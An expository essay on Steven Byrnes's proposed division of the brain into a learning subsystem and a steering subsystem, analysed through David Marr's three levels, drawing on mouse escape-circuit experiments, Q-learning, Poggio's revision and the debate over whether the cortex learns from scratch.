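# Marr's Levels of Analysis and the Division of the Brain into a Learner and a Steerer

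## The proposed division of the brain into two parts

The two-subsystem model of the brain is a hypothesis in theoretical neuroscience. It holds that most of the brain, by volume, starts life with nothing useful stored in it and becomes useful only by learning, while a much smaller part has working reflexes and drives from the start and supplies the signals that direct the learning. Steven Byrnes gives the fullest statement of the model in *Two subsystems* (2022), the third essay in a series on "brain-like AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence that uses the brain's main principles of learning and thought without copying its neurons. Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, calls the large part the Learning Subsystem, or learner, and the small part the Steering Subsystem, or steerer.

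According to the model, the brain has two jobs, each job is done by a different kind of procedure, and each procedure runs in its own part of the brain. These three claims belong to different levels of analysis, a distinction made by the vision scientist David Marr, and an objection to the model can apply to one level without applying to the others.

### Vocabulary from machine learning

Byrnes describes the learner in terms that come from artificial neural networks. Such a network is a program made of simple units with connections between them, and each connection carries an adjustable number, its weight. A unit multiplies every incoming signal x by the weight w of its connection, adds up the products, and passes on a value that depends on the sum:

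output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The wiring plan, or architecture, usually stays fixed. The network's abilities depend on its weights. Programmers normally set these at random at first (random initialisation), so an untrained network produces noise. A learning algorithm then changes the weights little by little, and any signal that drives those changes is a training signal.

In supervised learning, the training signal is an error, the gap between the network's output and the correct one. In reinforcement learning, it is a reward, a number that scores the result of the program's action without giving the correct answer. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The reward function is the rule that turns a situation into a reward. Byrnes points out that the same algorithm can master chess or Go, depending on the reward and the data it receives.

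The usual candidate for the brain's weights is the strength of its synapses, the junctions between neurons, though Byrnes leaves the matter open. He thinks the learner has billions or trillions of these adjustable weights and that they start at random values. On his account, the learning rules and the large-scale wiring are inborn, so "learning from scratch" does not mean starting as a blank slate.

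### Which regions learn and which steer

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022), the essay before *Two subsystems*, Byrnes assigns the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum to the learner. The cortex is the folded sheet that forms the outer surface of the human brain, and it takes part in perception, language, planning and voluntary movement. Byrnes uses the word broadly to include the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories. The striatum, beneath the cortex, helps to select actions and form habits. The amygdala, an almond-shaped group of cells deep in the temporal lobe, is best known for its role in fear; Byrnes counts part of it as cortex and part as striatum. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, helps to coordinate movement. Cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the volume of the human brain and the cerebellum about 10%.

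The steerer consists mainly of two regions, the hypothalamus and the brainstem. The hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain, regulates hunger, body temperature and hormones, and in rodents it contains cell groups that organise aggression and parenting. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing, heartbeat and many reflexes. The superior colliculus, in the upper brainstem, receives signals directly from the eyes and can turn the head or start a defensive reaction without input from the cortex.

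Signals pass between the two subsystems in both directions. The steerer sends the learner rewards, errors and control signals, such as a change in how fast some area learns. Byrnes uses this to explain how human and squirrel cortexes can run roughly similar algorithms but end up with such different skills. In an example he admits is oversimplified, the human brainstem might send a reward for high social status, and the squirrel's might send one for burying nuts. The steerer also does a good deal on its own. Byrnes compares its contents to what programmers call business logic, code that meets a series of specific practical requirements. When the body is cold, the steerer raises goosebumps. When the body is short of food, the steerer produces hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for finding something to eat, and cuts back on fertility and growth.

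Signals from the learner to the steerer are harder to explain, because the steerer has no concepts. People lie awake over debt, for example, although no cell group in the hypothalamus represents it. Byrnes proposes that some circuits in the learner train on the steerer's own activity. Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, illustrated the idea in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. In his example, a person instinctively flinches when something small and dark skitters towards them. Cells in the amygdala, for example, then learn to predict the flinch from whatever the cortex was representing a moment earlier. Because the cortex by then has a concept of spiders, those cells can later fire when someone says there is a spider on the person's back.

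### A mouse under an expanding shadow

Byrnes's recurring example is a mouse that sees a dark shape growing overhead, as it would if a bird of prey were diving at it. Laboratories can reproduce this with simple equipment. In *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses*, Conway, Autore and colleagues (2025) placed mice in an arena with a monitor for a ceiling and a plastic tube for a shelter. A black disc on the monitor grew from 2 to 20 degrees of visual angle in a quarter of a second, stayed for another quarter of a second, and vanished. It appeared fifteen times in all, and the mice ran for the tube or froze. *The neural circuits of innate fear*, a review, reports that reactions to such a disc can begin within 250 milliseconds, which leaves little time for elaborate processing.

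Evans, Stempel and colleagues (2018), in *A synaptic threshold mechanism for computing escape decisions*, worked out much of the circuit. Neurons in the deep layers of the superior colliculus become more active as the threat grows stronger. They connect directly to neurons in the periaqueductal gray, another part of the brainstem, whose activity tracks the choice to escape and controls how vigorously the mouse runs. The connection is weak and unreliable, but the mouse cannot escape without it. Evans and colleagues suggest that the weakness is useful because it makes the connection act as a threshold, which stops faint or brief signals from the colliculus but lets strong, sustained ones through to start the run.

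Byrnes argues that the mouse needs a separate visual system for this because of how its visual cortex works, though some writers regard the duplication as clumsy design. If the visual cortex learns its patterns during life, some of its neurons may come to respond to expanding dark shapes, but which neurons do so will differ from one animal to the next, so the genome cannot specify a connection from them. An inborn reaction needs a detector in a place that development can fix in advance. The argument is neat, but it depends on a claim that critics of the model dispute, that the cortex starts out with no useful patterns of its own.

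The response is inborn in the sense that a mouse does not have to learn about birds, but the circuit is not ready at birth and ordinary visual experience affects how it develops. Narushima, Agetsuma and Nabekura (2022), in *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, tested young mice that had never seen the disc. At 16 days, shortly after their eyes open, 11 out of 12 failed to escape. At three weeks the mice escaped on about 18% of trials, and at four weeks on about 66%. Mice kept in the dark for the week before the test escaped on 22% of trials, against 54% for mice kept in the same kind of box with normal lighting, and the dark-reared mice froze more often instead.

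Besides fleeing by reflex, the mouse learns to avoid places where the disc has appeared, as several experiments that Conway and colleagues review have found. Vale, Evans and Branco (2017), in *Rapid Spatial Learning Controls Instinctive Defensive Behavior in Mice*, showed that mice quickly learn the layout of a new place and use it to guide their escape. The retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain, probably contributes to this learning. Cheng, Fournier and Todd (2024), in *Retrosplenial cortex and aversive conditioning*, review its part in learning about places and about cues that predict mild shocks. In Byrnes's terms, the colliculus and the areas it works with produce the flight, which then serves, or the alarm behind it does, as a training signal. The cortex already represents the corner by the wall, and cells that receive this information learn to predict trouble there.

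The experiment by Conway and colleagues nearly separates the two processes. They showed mice the disc day after day without harm until the animals stopped reacting. A single training session that paired the disc with a foot shock brought the freezing back. The team had already tagged the hippocampal cells that responded when the mice first saw the disc, so that a laser could silence them. Silencing these cells did not affect the original, inborn reaction. After the shock training, it stopped the freezing, which returned 90 seconds later with the laser off. The same animals froze at the same disc in both cases, but only the relearned reaction depended on these cells in the hippocampus, which is part of Byrnes's learner. The midbrain may still have been involved after the retraining, however. Its calcium signals stayed low, but the expression of a gene that active neurons switch on had returned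 to normal levels.

### Who holds the view

Byrnes credits Jeff Hawkins's *A Thousand Brains* (2021) with pushing him towards the two-part picture. The book opens with a chapter on the "old brain" and the "new brain". Hawkins's new brain is the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex. The cerebellum and the striatum therefore belong to his old brain, whereas Byrnes puts them in the learner. Byrnes also avoids the words "old" and "new" because they recall a discredited theory that the brain evolved in stacked layers.

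Marblestone, in an essay for Asterisk, adopts Byrnes's scheme almost unchanged. He focuses on the training signals and suspects that much of the sophistication evolution produced lies in them, while AI researchers have mostly settled for simple ones such as "predict the next word". He says the theory is "far from validated in its details" and thinks that testing it properly would require large brain-mapping projects. The cosmologist George Ellis and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms make a similar division in *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017), between "hard-wired" and "soft-wired" domains. Byrnes calls their book the closest match to his hypothesis he has found in the literature.

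Many researchers would reject the idea. Byrnes lists evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that the mind contains specialised inborn modules, and people who think of evolution as a kind of pretraining that gives the cortex useful settings from the start. He is unsure what the rest of the field would think, because in his experience few neuroscientists have asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch.

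Byrnes has revised the account more than once. In July 2024 he removed two structures from the learner: the thalamus, which relays signals to and from the cortex, and the pallidum, a neighbour of the striatum. The learner's share of the brain went from 96% to "more than 90%", and the rest of the theory stayed the same. In January 2026 he announced a *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, with a fuller discussion of brain plasticity and a better survey of who agrees with him. The changelog for the essay on learning from scratch lists no major change of substance in that round.

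### When the regions do not fit

Two studies in mice also seem to conflict with the map. Wei and colleagues (2015), in *Processing of visually evoked innate fear by a non-canonical thalamic pathway*, traced a second route out of the superior colliculus, which runs through the thalamus to the amygdala. When they damaged the amygdala, mice lost the full range of defensive reactions to the overhead shape. Mice do not have to learn these reactions, yet Byrnes assigns the amygdala to the learner. Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025), in *Overwriting an instinct*, found a problem on the steerer's side. Mice need certain visual areas of the cortex while they are learning to ignore a harmless shadow, but not afterwards, because the lasting change lies outside the cortex, in the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus.

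If a biologist shows that the regions do not divide as neatly as Byrnes draws them, it is debatable whether that refutes the proposal, corrects a detail, or leaves it untouched. Byrnes can reply that he expected minor exceptions, and move a border, as he did in 2024. He can also reply that the mouse still has an unlearned reaction and a learned one, whichever tissue each runs through. A critic might answer that if the borders can always move, the proposal is no longer a claim about the brain. One reader, who had raised several biological objections under the essay on learning from scratch, was milder and wrote, "Perhaps my points don't even affect your core argument about AI Safety."

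## Marr's three levels, applied to a system that learns

Marr devised his levels of analysis after becoming dissatisfied with one of his own theories. In 1969 he proposed that the cerebellum is a memory for motor skills, in which each of 15 million Purkinje cells, a type of large neuron, can learn more than 200 patterns. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of *Vision* (Marr, 1982), he still thought that something like this might be correct, but the theory had not helped him program a mechanical arm. It implied that a versatile arm would need a very large and rather simple memory, but did not explain why or what to put in it. Byrnes's assignment of the cerebellum to the learner leaves a similar gap, because someone can know that a region learns without knowing what it learns or for what purpose.

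Marr concluded that neuroscientists and psychologists were describing cells and behaviour without stating the problem the brain was solving. He and Tomaso Poggio argued that understanding an information-processing machine requires explaining it at three levels.

### The cash register

Marr illustrates them with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the analyst asks what the device does and why. The register adds. Addition turns a pair of numbers into one number, (3, 4) into 7, and it has properties that hold however anyone writes the numbers down:

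a + 0 = a
a + b = b + a
(a + b) + c = a + (b + c)
a + (−a) = 0

Marr explains why the register adds rather than multiplies by appealing to what shoppers think is fair. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which the goods reach the cashier should not affect the bill, and neither should sorting them into two piles and paying for each separately. A customer who returns an item for a refund should have spent nothing on it. These expectations correspond to the four properties, and multiplication does not satisfy them all. A register that multiplied prices would charge nothing for a full trolley if it contained one free item. Marr says that the conditions define addition, but they also fit some other operations, such as cubing the prices, adding the cubes and taking the cube root. The derivation therefore needs at least one more condition, for example that ten identical tins cost ten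 times as much as one.

At the algorithmic level, the analyst asks which representation and procedure carry out the computation. The register might use decimal numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds 9. Thirty-seven can also be written as 100101 in binary or XXXVII in Roman numerals. The choice affects which procedures are practical, since multiplication, for example, is harder with Roman numerals than with decimal ones.

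The implementation level concerns how physical parts carry out the procedure. A child with a pencil may follow the same steps as the transistors in a cash register. Marr's other example is a machine that plays noughts and crosses and cannot lose. It is made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, but runs the same algorithm that people usually program into computers.

Marr describes the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". A device's task and its hardware both influence the choice of algorithm, but many algorithms remain possible. Evidence against one algorithm can therefore leave the description of the task unchanged, as it did in Marr's own work on stereo vision. In 1976 he and Poggio published an algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not use it, and in 1979 they replaced it with another but kept their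 account of the problem.

### Why this function suits this environment

Many commentators treat the computational level as a description of which outputs go with which inputs. In *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, the philosophers Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) object that this leaves out the "why" half of Marr's question, which can be answered only by looking outside the mechanism.

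They take an example from the brainstem. To hold the eyes on a target, the brain has to convert signals about how fast the eyes should move into signals about where they should point. A network called the neural integrator does this by adding up velocity v over time to obtain position E:

E(t) = E(0) + ∫₀ᵗ v(s) ds

The "what" is integration, and the "why" is that the distance an eye has turned is the integral of its velocity. The calculation in the brain has the same structure as the thing it controls, and a network that multiplied or factorised its inputs would send the eyes to the wrong place. Researchers also used this fact to discover what the network does. Their recordings showed velocity signals going in and position signals coming out, and since they already knew how velocity and position are related, they inferred that the cells were integrating. The relevant facts about the environment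 are not always so easy to identify, and Bechtel and Shagrir think Marr was too optimistic that they would be obvious.

Here the "environment" is part of the animal's own body. By the same reasoning, the environment of Byrnes's learner includes the steerer as well as the outside world, because the steerer's rewards and errors help determine which outputs are worth learning.

### Wholes, parts and places

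Marr's levels are different questions about the same system, whatever its size. They are distinct from levels of organisation, which run from wholes to parts, as when a brain contains regions, a region contains circuits, and a circuit contains neurons and synapses. Zednik, in *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*, points out that an analyst can ask all three of Marr's questions at several levels of organisation. In the mouse's escape circuit, for instance, the task of one midbrain connection is to pick out the threats worth running from, its procedure is a threshold, and weak synapses implement it. The computational level is therefore not reserved for the whole brain, nor the implementation level for single cells. The division into wholes and parts may itself be too neat for the brain, since *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* argues that circuits and networks overlap and cut across levels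 of organisation.

Asking which brain region carries out a procedure is a question of localisation, which is separate from Marr's three questions. His third question is how matter carries out an algorithm, and naming a region does not answer it. In cats, monkeys and goldfish, for example, the integrator for horizontal eye movements appears to sit in two small cell groups in the brainstem. Someone who knows only this knows where to put an electrode, but not how the cells keep a running total. Localisation also presupposes some description of the procedure, because it links that procedure to a piece of tissue.

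Zednik would reject this division because he equates the implementation level with the "where" question. He argues that if the algorithmic level described how a mechanism works in abstract terms and the implementation level described it in physical terms, scientists would be answering the same question twice, and the physical answer would make the abstract one unnecessary. He therefore assigns a mechanism's operations to the algorithmic level and the parts where they happen to the implementation level. Marr gives him some support by tying neuroanatomy mainly to the implementation level. The disagreement is partly about labels, though, because Zednik also separates an operation from its location. He adds that researchers have often worked out what a mechanism does only after identifying its parts, so the search does not always start from the procedure.

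In *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, the psychologist Love (2015) compares mapping an ill-defined mental function onto the brain to phrenology, the old practice of reading character from bumps on the skull. He recommends localising the steps of an explicit model instead. In one study he reports, volunteers sorted objects into two categories using a rule with exceptions. Love and his colleagues fitted a learning model to the volunteers' choices and calculated, for each trial, the strength of the model's recognition signal and the size of its correction after feedback. They found brain activity that followed both quantities in the medial temporal lobe, the area that includes the hippocampus.

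The claim that the cortex learns from scratch also combines a kind of procedure, learning from scratch, with a place, the cortex. An experiment could show that the cortex doesn't learn from scratch but another part of the brain does.

### A learner contains two algorithms

The cash register leaves the factory able to add. A system that learns needs a second description, because the procedure that it uses today is the product of another one. In symbols:

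new weights = L(old weights, experience)
output = f(input, weights)

L is the learning rule, and f with its current weights is the learned procedure. On Byrnes's account, human and squirrel cortexes roughly share L but differ in their weights, which are the learned content.

Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, apply Marr's questions to the deep Q-network, a program that learned to play Atari video games. At the computational level, its goal is to choose actions that maximise reward, given what appears on the screen. At the algorithmic level, it uses Q-learning. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that it can expect if it takes action a in situation s, and it corrects the estimate after each move:

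Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The number γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction. The expression in square brackets is the error, or the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one. Other rules, such as SARSA, have the same goal but use different steps. Hamrick and Mohamed place the design of the neural network and its surrounding software at the implementation level. This software includes a store of past experience that the program reuses for training.

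All of this describes the learning rule. After training on Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the program also contains a way of playing Breakout, and the three questions apply to that too.

| Level | The learning rule | The learned procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computational | Find a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible | Keep the ball in play and knock out bricks |
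| Algorithmic | Q-learning | The steps by which this network turns pixels into a score for each move |
| Implementation | The software and hardware that change the weights | The software and hardware that apply the finished weights |

At Marr's middle level, the level of the algorithm, programmers wrote the learning rule, but nobody wrote the procedure that the network learned, so researchers have to study the trained network to find out what it is.

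Which level a component belongs to also depends on the system under study. Hamrick and Mohamed first treat the program's visual network as part of its implementation. When they then analyse the network by itself, its design belongs to the algorithmic level, as one of several ways to recognise things wherever they appear on the screen. Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, has complained that such a program does not really know what a paddle or a ball is. Hamrick and Mohamed show that this could be a complaint about the goal, which is defined by points rather than objects, or about the network, which may represent objects badly. People who confuse the two complaints can argue for a long time, because a reply to one does not answer the other.

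### Poggio's revision

Thirty years after *Vision*, Poggio's *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012) called the absence of learning from the book "a surprising omission" and added two levels above Marr's three. Evolution is at the top, followed by learning and development as a single level, then computation, algorithms, and hardware, which in an animal means cells and circuits. Poggio's reason was that engineers who know how to make a machine learn to recognise objects can build one without knowing which procedure it will end up using. He suggested that a description of the learning algorithm and its starting assumptions might even be "deeper and more useful" than a description of what it has learned.

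Poggio's view is close to the opposite of Marr's complaint about the cerebellum. Marr had a learning mechanism and wanted to know what should go into it, whereas Poggio thought the mechanism and its assumptions could be most of the explanation. Whether they are depends on the goal. A learning rule and a good supply of faces may be enough to build a system that recognises faces, but predicting what a particular trained system will do with an unfamiliar input requires some knowledge of the procedure it learned.

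Poggio ended his paper with doubts from two friends. Joel Leibo asked whether evolution was just another learning algorithm, which would make "learning" and "evolution" two answers to Marr's second question rather than separate levels. Keith Nishihara thought it more useful to give learning its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms, alongside those of an ability such as vision. Poggio admitted that alternatives like these might be "logically better". Nishihara's version is easier to apply to the brain because it includes both the learning algorithm and the algorithm behind the ability, and analyzes each at the same three levels.

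Poggio also gives an example of a computational theory of learning. By his rough count, moving, turning and resizing a single object in the visual field produces at least 10⁸ distinguishable images of it, whereas people can tell apart perhaps 10² or 10³ kinds of dog. Most of the variety in images therefore comes from viewpoint, and a visual system that first learns to discount viewpoint might need only one example of a new face instead of about 10⁸. Poggio proposes that learning to do this, during development, is the main job of the visual areas that recognise objects. This is the kind of explanation Bechtel and Shagrir ask for, because a fact about the world explains why discounting viewpoint is worth learning.

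He did not think that good learning rules alone could explain intelligence. He wrote that people and animals do so well partly because evolution has given them "a huge platform of knowledge and priors" (a prior is an assumption that a learner has before it sees any data). Byrnes could accept this if the priors lie in the steerer, the large-scale wiring or the learning rules, but not if they are useful weights that the cortex starts with.

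### Does a general learner have the tidier theory?

Before *Vision*, Marr asked in *Artificial Intelligence* (1977) whether every problem that brains solve has a clean computational theory. Where one exists, he called it a Type 1 theory. For example, mathematicians can define the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, without mentioning any method for calculating it. Other problems may be solved only by many processes acting at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description". Marr called an account of such a problem a Type 2 theory, and his example was protein folding. As the chain of amino acids moves, only a few of the possible forces matter at any moment, but those few are decisive, so a theory that leaves out some forces for simplicity will probably fail. The most promising work at the time simulated the folding in detail.

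A single general learning rule seems to be a candidate for Type 1. A collection of instincts seems closer to Type 2, especially since Byrnes compares the steerer to business logic. Marr also expected evolution to have added modules one by one, with no single theory behind them.

His examples point the other way. One of his Type 1 cases is an inborn reflex, Poggio and Werner Reichardt's account of how a housefly steers. According to Marr, about five separate, rigid and very fast systems control the fly's flight. One of them makes the fly land when the scene ahead expands quickly enough, much as a growing shadow makes a mouse run. Another keeps the fly pointed at a moving target, and two terms describe its visual input completely:

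r(ψ)ψ̇ + D(ψ)

The angle ψ is the target's direction, and ψ̇ is how fast that angle changes. D keeps the target centred, and r is nearly constant. With these settings a fly can intercept another fly a few inches away, but it would miss an elephant at a hundred yards. This gives a clean theory of an instinct, whereas Marr suspected that Type 2 cases include English grammar and the way people separate a figure from its background. In Byrnes's scheme, both would depend heavily on the cortex.

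Marr reserved the term "Type 2" for processes that affect one another so much that nobody can describe them separately. The fly's systems are largely independent, so putting several clean theories of them side by side does not produce a Type 2 theory. The steerer comes closer to Type 2 where its circuits depend on each other, as in its response to a food shortage.

Within the learner, the learning rule is a better candidate for a Type 1 theory than the learned procedure, which may have no description much shorter than its weights. Even for the learning rule, a short statement of the goal can mislead. Marr remarks that "take the opponent's king" states the aim of chess but hardly begins to describe the problem, and "maximise reward" has the same weakness. He also warned that the two types are the ends of a spectrum, and that failing to find a Type 1 theory does not show that none exists. The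 distinction between the types therefore does not match the division between learner and steerer, and a brain region's untidiness is poor evidence about which of the two it belongs to.

### Can anyone keep the levels apart?

In *Cross Talk opposing view* (2024), the neuroscientist Pillow, who used to teach Marr's levels, argues that his field should stop treating them as its default framework. He objects first to Marr's preference for the computational level. Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. Pillow agrees that theory has sometimes succeeded before the biology was known. In 1948, Lloyd Jeffress worked out how a brain could locate a sound from the difference in its arrival time at the two ears, long before anyone found such a circuit. But Pillow thinks this approach has done badly on harder problems. Marr's own theory of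 vision became a dead end for computer vision, and programs that learn from huge collections of images overtook it. Meanwhile, experimenters came across important things that no analysis of the problem had predicted, such as grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves.

Poggio's 2012 paper contains awkward evidence for Pillow's side. In it, Poggio cited Marr's view that a theory of neural networks is worthless unless it explains what they are for or stays close to known biology, and dismissed deep learning as probably "just a distraction". Deep networks went on to transform computer vision even though no one had supplied the missing theory.

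Pillow also doubts that the levels can be separated in a brain as they can in a computer. A neural network's wiring and learning rule often determine what it can compute, so changing these supposed details may change the task it ends up performing. This matters for the two-part model because, if the learner's inborn wiring and learning rules strongly favour one outcome, it is hard to say how much of that outcome the animal learned.

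Pillow's remaining complaint is that the scheme is arbitrary. Other writers have proposed two levels, or four or more, and he thinks one could place a recurrent neural network (one with loops in its wiring) at any of Marr's three. Separating the learning algorithm from the algorithm that the trained network runs resolves part of this difficulty. Someone who trains such a network and someone who analyzes a trained one are studying different things, so it is not surprising that they place it at different levels.

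Love argues that theories at any single level have too few constraints. When a computational theory fails to match behaviour, its author can change the assumed goal or environment until it fits. Love aims this criticism mainly at Bayesian theories, which explain behaviour as the best possible inference from uncertain evidence. Bechtel and Shagrir note that Marr wanted the function the brain actually computes, whereas the Bayesians start from the function it ought to compute. Love's criticism also applies to Marr's version, as the cash register's missing condition suggests. Love proposes starting at the middle level, with an explicit algorithm. An algorithm predicts behaviour and can also guide the analysis of brain recordings, so both behavioural and neural evidence constrain it.

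Pillow's opponent was Máté Lengyel of the University of Cambridge, whom he had debated at a 2019 symposium on Marr's legacy. Lengyel (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience*, argues that the levels are still valuable after nearly 40 years. Mueller and Palmer, in *Towards a Computational Model of Reality*, describe his position as pluralistic and building on Marr's insight. Pillow does not want to abandon the levels altogether either, so the two men disagree less than their titles suggest.

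Bechtel and Shagrir give a concrete reason for keeping the middle level distinct. If X inhibits Y and Y inhibits X, then over a wide range of conditions the pair behaves as a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and stays on until the input falls much lower. Biologists found this pattern in gene networks, but any parts that affect each other in this way would behave the same. A complete list of the molecules in one cell would not reveal what these systems have in common.

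The levels have helped to explain at least one long dispute close to Byrnes's subject, the one over mental modules. *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* traces much of it to a confusion of levels, with the philosopher Jerry Fodor describing the mind at one level and evolutionary psychologists at another. But people can also use the levels to avoid contrary evidence. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* accuses supporters of the Bayesian theory of turning Marr's framework into "a rhetorical escape hatch", moving to a different level whenever the evidence at one goes against them. Byrnes would be open to the same charge if he answered every contrary finding about a brain region by appealing to the procedure. His claim about the procedure has to rule something out, such as a useful pattern of connections in the learner that did not come from learning.

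## What "learning from scratch" asserts

Byrnes's claim about procedure needs an exact definition to rule anything out. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* defines the term by usefulness. A part of the brain learns from scratch if its output signals initially improve the animal's fitness no more often than chance, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime.

The two equations for a system that learns need a little more detail here, with separate symbols for the architecture, A, and the training signal, s:

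y = f(x; A, θ)
θ(t+1) = U(θ(t), x, s)

Here x is the input, y is the output, and θ is the set of weights. The function f uses the weights, and the learning rule U changes them. The claim is that with θ(0), the weights before any learning, y is no more useful to the animal than noise would be.

The genome may fix everything else, including f, A and U and settings such as how fast each area learns. These settings may change with age or from moment to moment. The inborn part need not be simple. Byrnes writes that a cortex with 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts would still count as learning from scratch, although he doubts that the cortex is like that.

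The starting weights don't have to be random. Byrnes gives the example of an empty flash drive, which is orderly but contains nothing useful. A random network may also contain something useful by chance. Byrnes discusses a book by the neuroscientist Buzsáki, in which experience picks out patterns from a "preexisting dictionary of nonsense words" that the brain generates by itself. Byrnes doesn't object to this, because a pattern that happens to be useful doesn't help the animal until learning picks it out.

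### Inborn bias without inborn content

A convolutional network, the standard design for recognising images before about 2020, shows how much can be built into a system that still learns from scratch. Each unit in its first layer looks at a small patch of the picture, and all the units in one set share the same few weights. For a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, the unit at position (i, j) computes

y(i, j) = Σ w(a, b) x(i + a, j + b), with a and b each running over −1, 0 and 1

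before passing the sum on. If every pixel of a 28 × 28 picture had its own connection to every unit in a layer of the same size, the layer would need 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights. The convolutional version needs nine. Its wiring builds in two assumptions, that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern is worth detecting wherever it appears. These are strong biases, and they suit photographs well. But if the nine weights are random numbers, the layer detects nothing in particular.

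In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment that separates this kind of bias from inborn content. They trained a nine-layer convolutional network with about 1.4 million weights to sort colour photographs into ten categories, such as cats and aeroplanes. It got 10% right with random weights, the same as guessing, and 89% after full training. They then built a sort of genome for it, a set of much smaller networks that take the labels of two units and return the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network briefly, trained the small ones to reproduce its weights, rebuilt the large network from the small ones, and repeated the cycle many times. The rebuilt network scored 76% before any further training, although its "genome" had 92 times fewer parameters than the network.

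Both versions have the same architecture and therefore the same bias towards local, movable patterns. The rebuilt one starts with useful weights, so only the random one learns from scratch. A control experiment on a simpler network, which read handwritten digits, confirmed that the ability depended on which weight each connection had. The rebuilt digit network began at 94% accuracy but fell to chance when the team shuffled its weights among the connections.

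This distinction narrows the disagreement between Byrnes and Zador. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms, and he gives the wiring of convolutional networks as an example of a constraint that evolution could supply. Byrnes can accept that example because it concerns A. But Zador uses "wiring" for both the pattern of connections and their strengths, so his case for inborn structure also covers θ(0), which is where he and Byrnes disagree about the cortex.

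Another result from Shuvaev and colleagues shows a gap in the definition. They gave inborn weights only to the network's lowest layer, left the other layers random, and trained the network to read house numbers. It reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 when they copied the lowest layer directly from a trained network. Because the upper layers were random, its answers should have started out near chance. The network therefore learns from scratch if judged by its final output, even though its first layer contains useful inborn content. A cortex could likewise have working edge detectors at birth but not yet be able to use them. Byrnes plainly means to exclude this, since he rejects the idea that evolution "pretrains" the cortex. So the definition has to apply to each stage separately and count an output as useful if it helps the next stage learn.

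### Neither a blank slate nor nurture over nature

A learner with an elaborate A and U is not a blank slate, and Byrnes thinks the cortex's learning rules evolved to make particular things learnable. Most matter never learns anything, and the tissue that learns language does so because of how it computes.

Learning from scratch is also compatible with behaviour that people rightly call innate. One reason is that the steerer does not learn from scratch, and the definition allows for both its reflexes and the changes that experience makes to its circuits. The learner can also produce innate behaviour. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song is good but has no instructions for singing one. A learner could find those instructions by trial and error. If every bird of the species judged songs by the same standard, their songs would be much alike, and a biologist would have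 good reason to call them inborn, even though the instructions for producing them were learned.

A skill's presence in every member of a species therefore doesn't show that the learner started with it, and neither does its early appearance. By Byrnes's count, a three-month-old baby has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn, and some learning may take place in the womb.

### One algorithm for the whole cortex

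The first of Byrnes's two structural arguments starts from cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs a more or less similar algorithm. In an adult, different areas of the cortex deal with sight, sound, movement, language and planning. If they all run much the same algorithm, something else has to explain these differences, and learning can. Engineers have trained a single network design, the transformer, to produce text, images, music or robot commands, depending on the data. Byrnes says he can't make sense of a uniform cortex that does not learn from scratch.

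He knows that the cortex is not the same everywhere. Most of it has six layers of cells but some has three, the thickness of the layers varies, and one well-known map distinguishes 180 areas. He classes these differences as variations in architecture and settings. As evidence, he points out that the three-layered and six-layered kinds change gradually from one to the other. An engineer can likewise shrink parts of a neural network until they vanish and have a working learner at every step, but no gradual series of useful programs leads from a sorting algorithm to an unrelated one.

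Jan, a commenter under the essay who builds models of brain development, replied that areas also differ in how they develop and that hardly anyone believes in literal uniformity. Byrnes answered that even Jeff Hawkins, the best-known advocate of uniformity, claims only that the areas have a lot in common. Jan conceded that most computational neuroscientists ignore the differences and that "so far nothing terribly bad happened".

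The weak point is the step from uniformity, which is a claim about f and U, to learning from scratch, which is a claim about θ(0). Two areas could run the same algorithm but start with different useful weights, just as two transformers of the same design can have weights for translating or for composing music. This is roughly what people mean by evolutionary pretraining. To rule it out, Byrnes needs a further reason to think that the genome cannot supply each area with its own weights. Learning from scratch could be true even if uniformity were false, as his remark about 50,000 algorithms implies.

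### Random wiring and the size of the genome

Jan asked why evolution wouldn't have given the cortex a head start. The world has contained edges for as long as animals have had eyes, so a cortex that began with edge detectors would seem to have an advantage. Shuvaev and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an animal's chance of surviving each time step falls in proportion to its error rate. Within several dozen generations, animals that perform well from birth replace those that have to learn everything. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that the model is too simple to explain why mammals are helpless for so long, but the learning-from-scratch hypothesis still has to account for the selection pressure the model describes.

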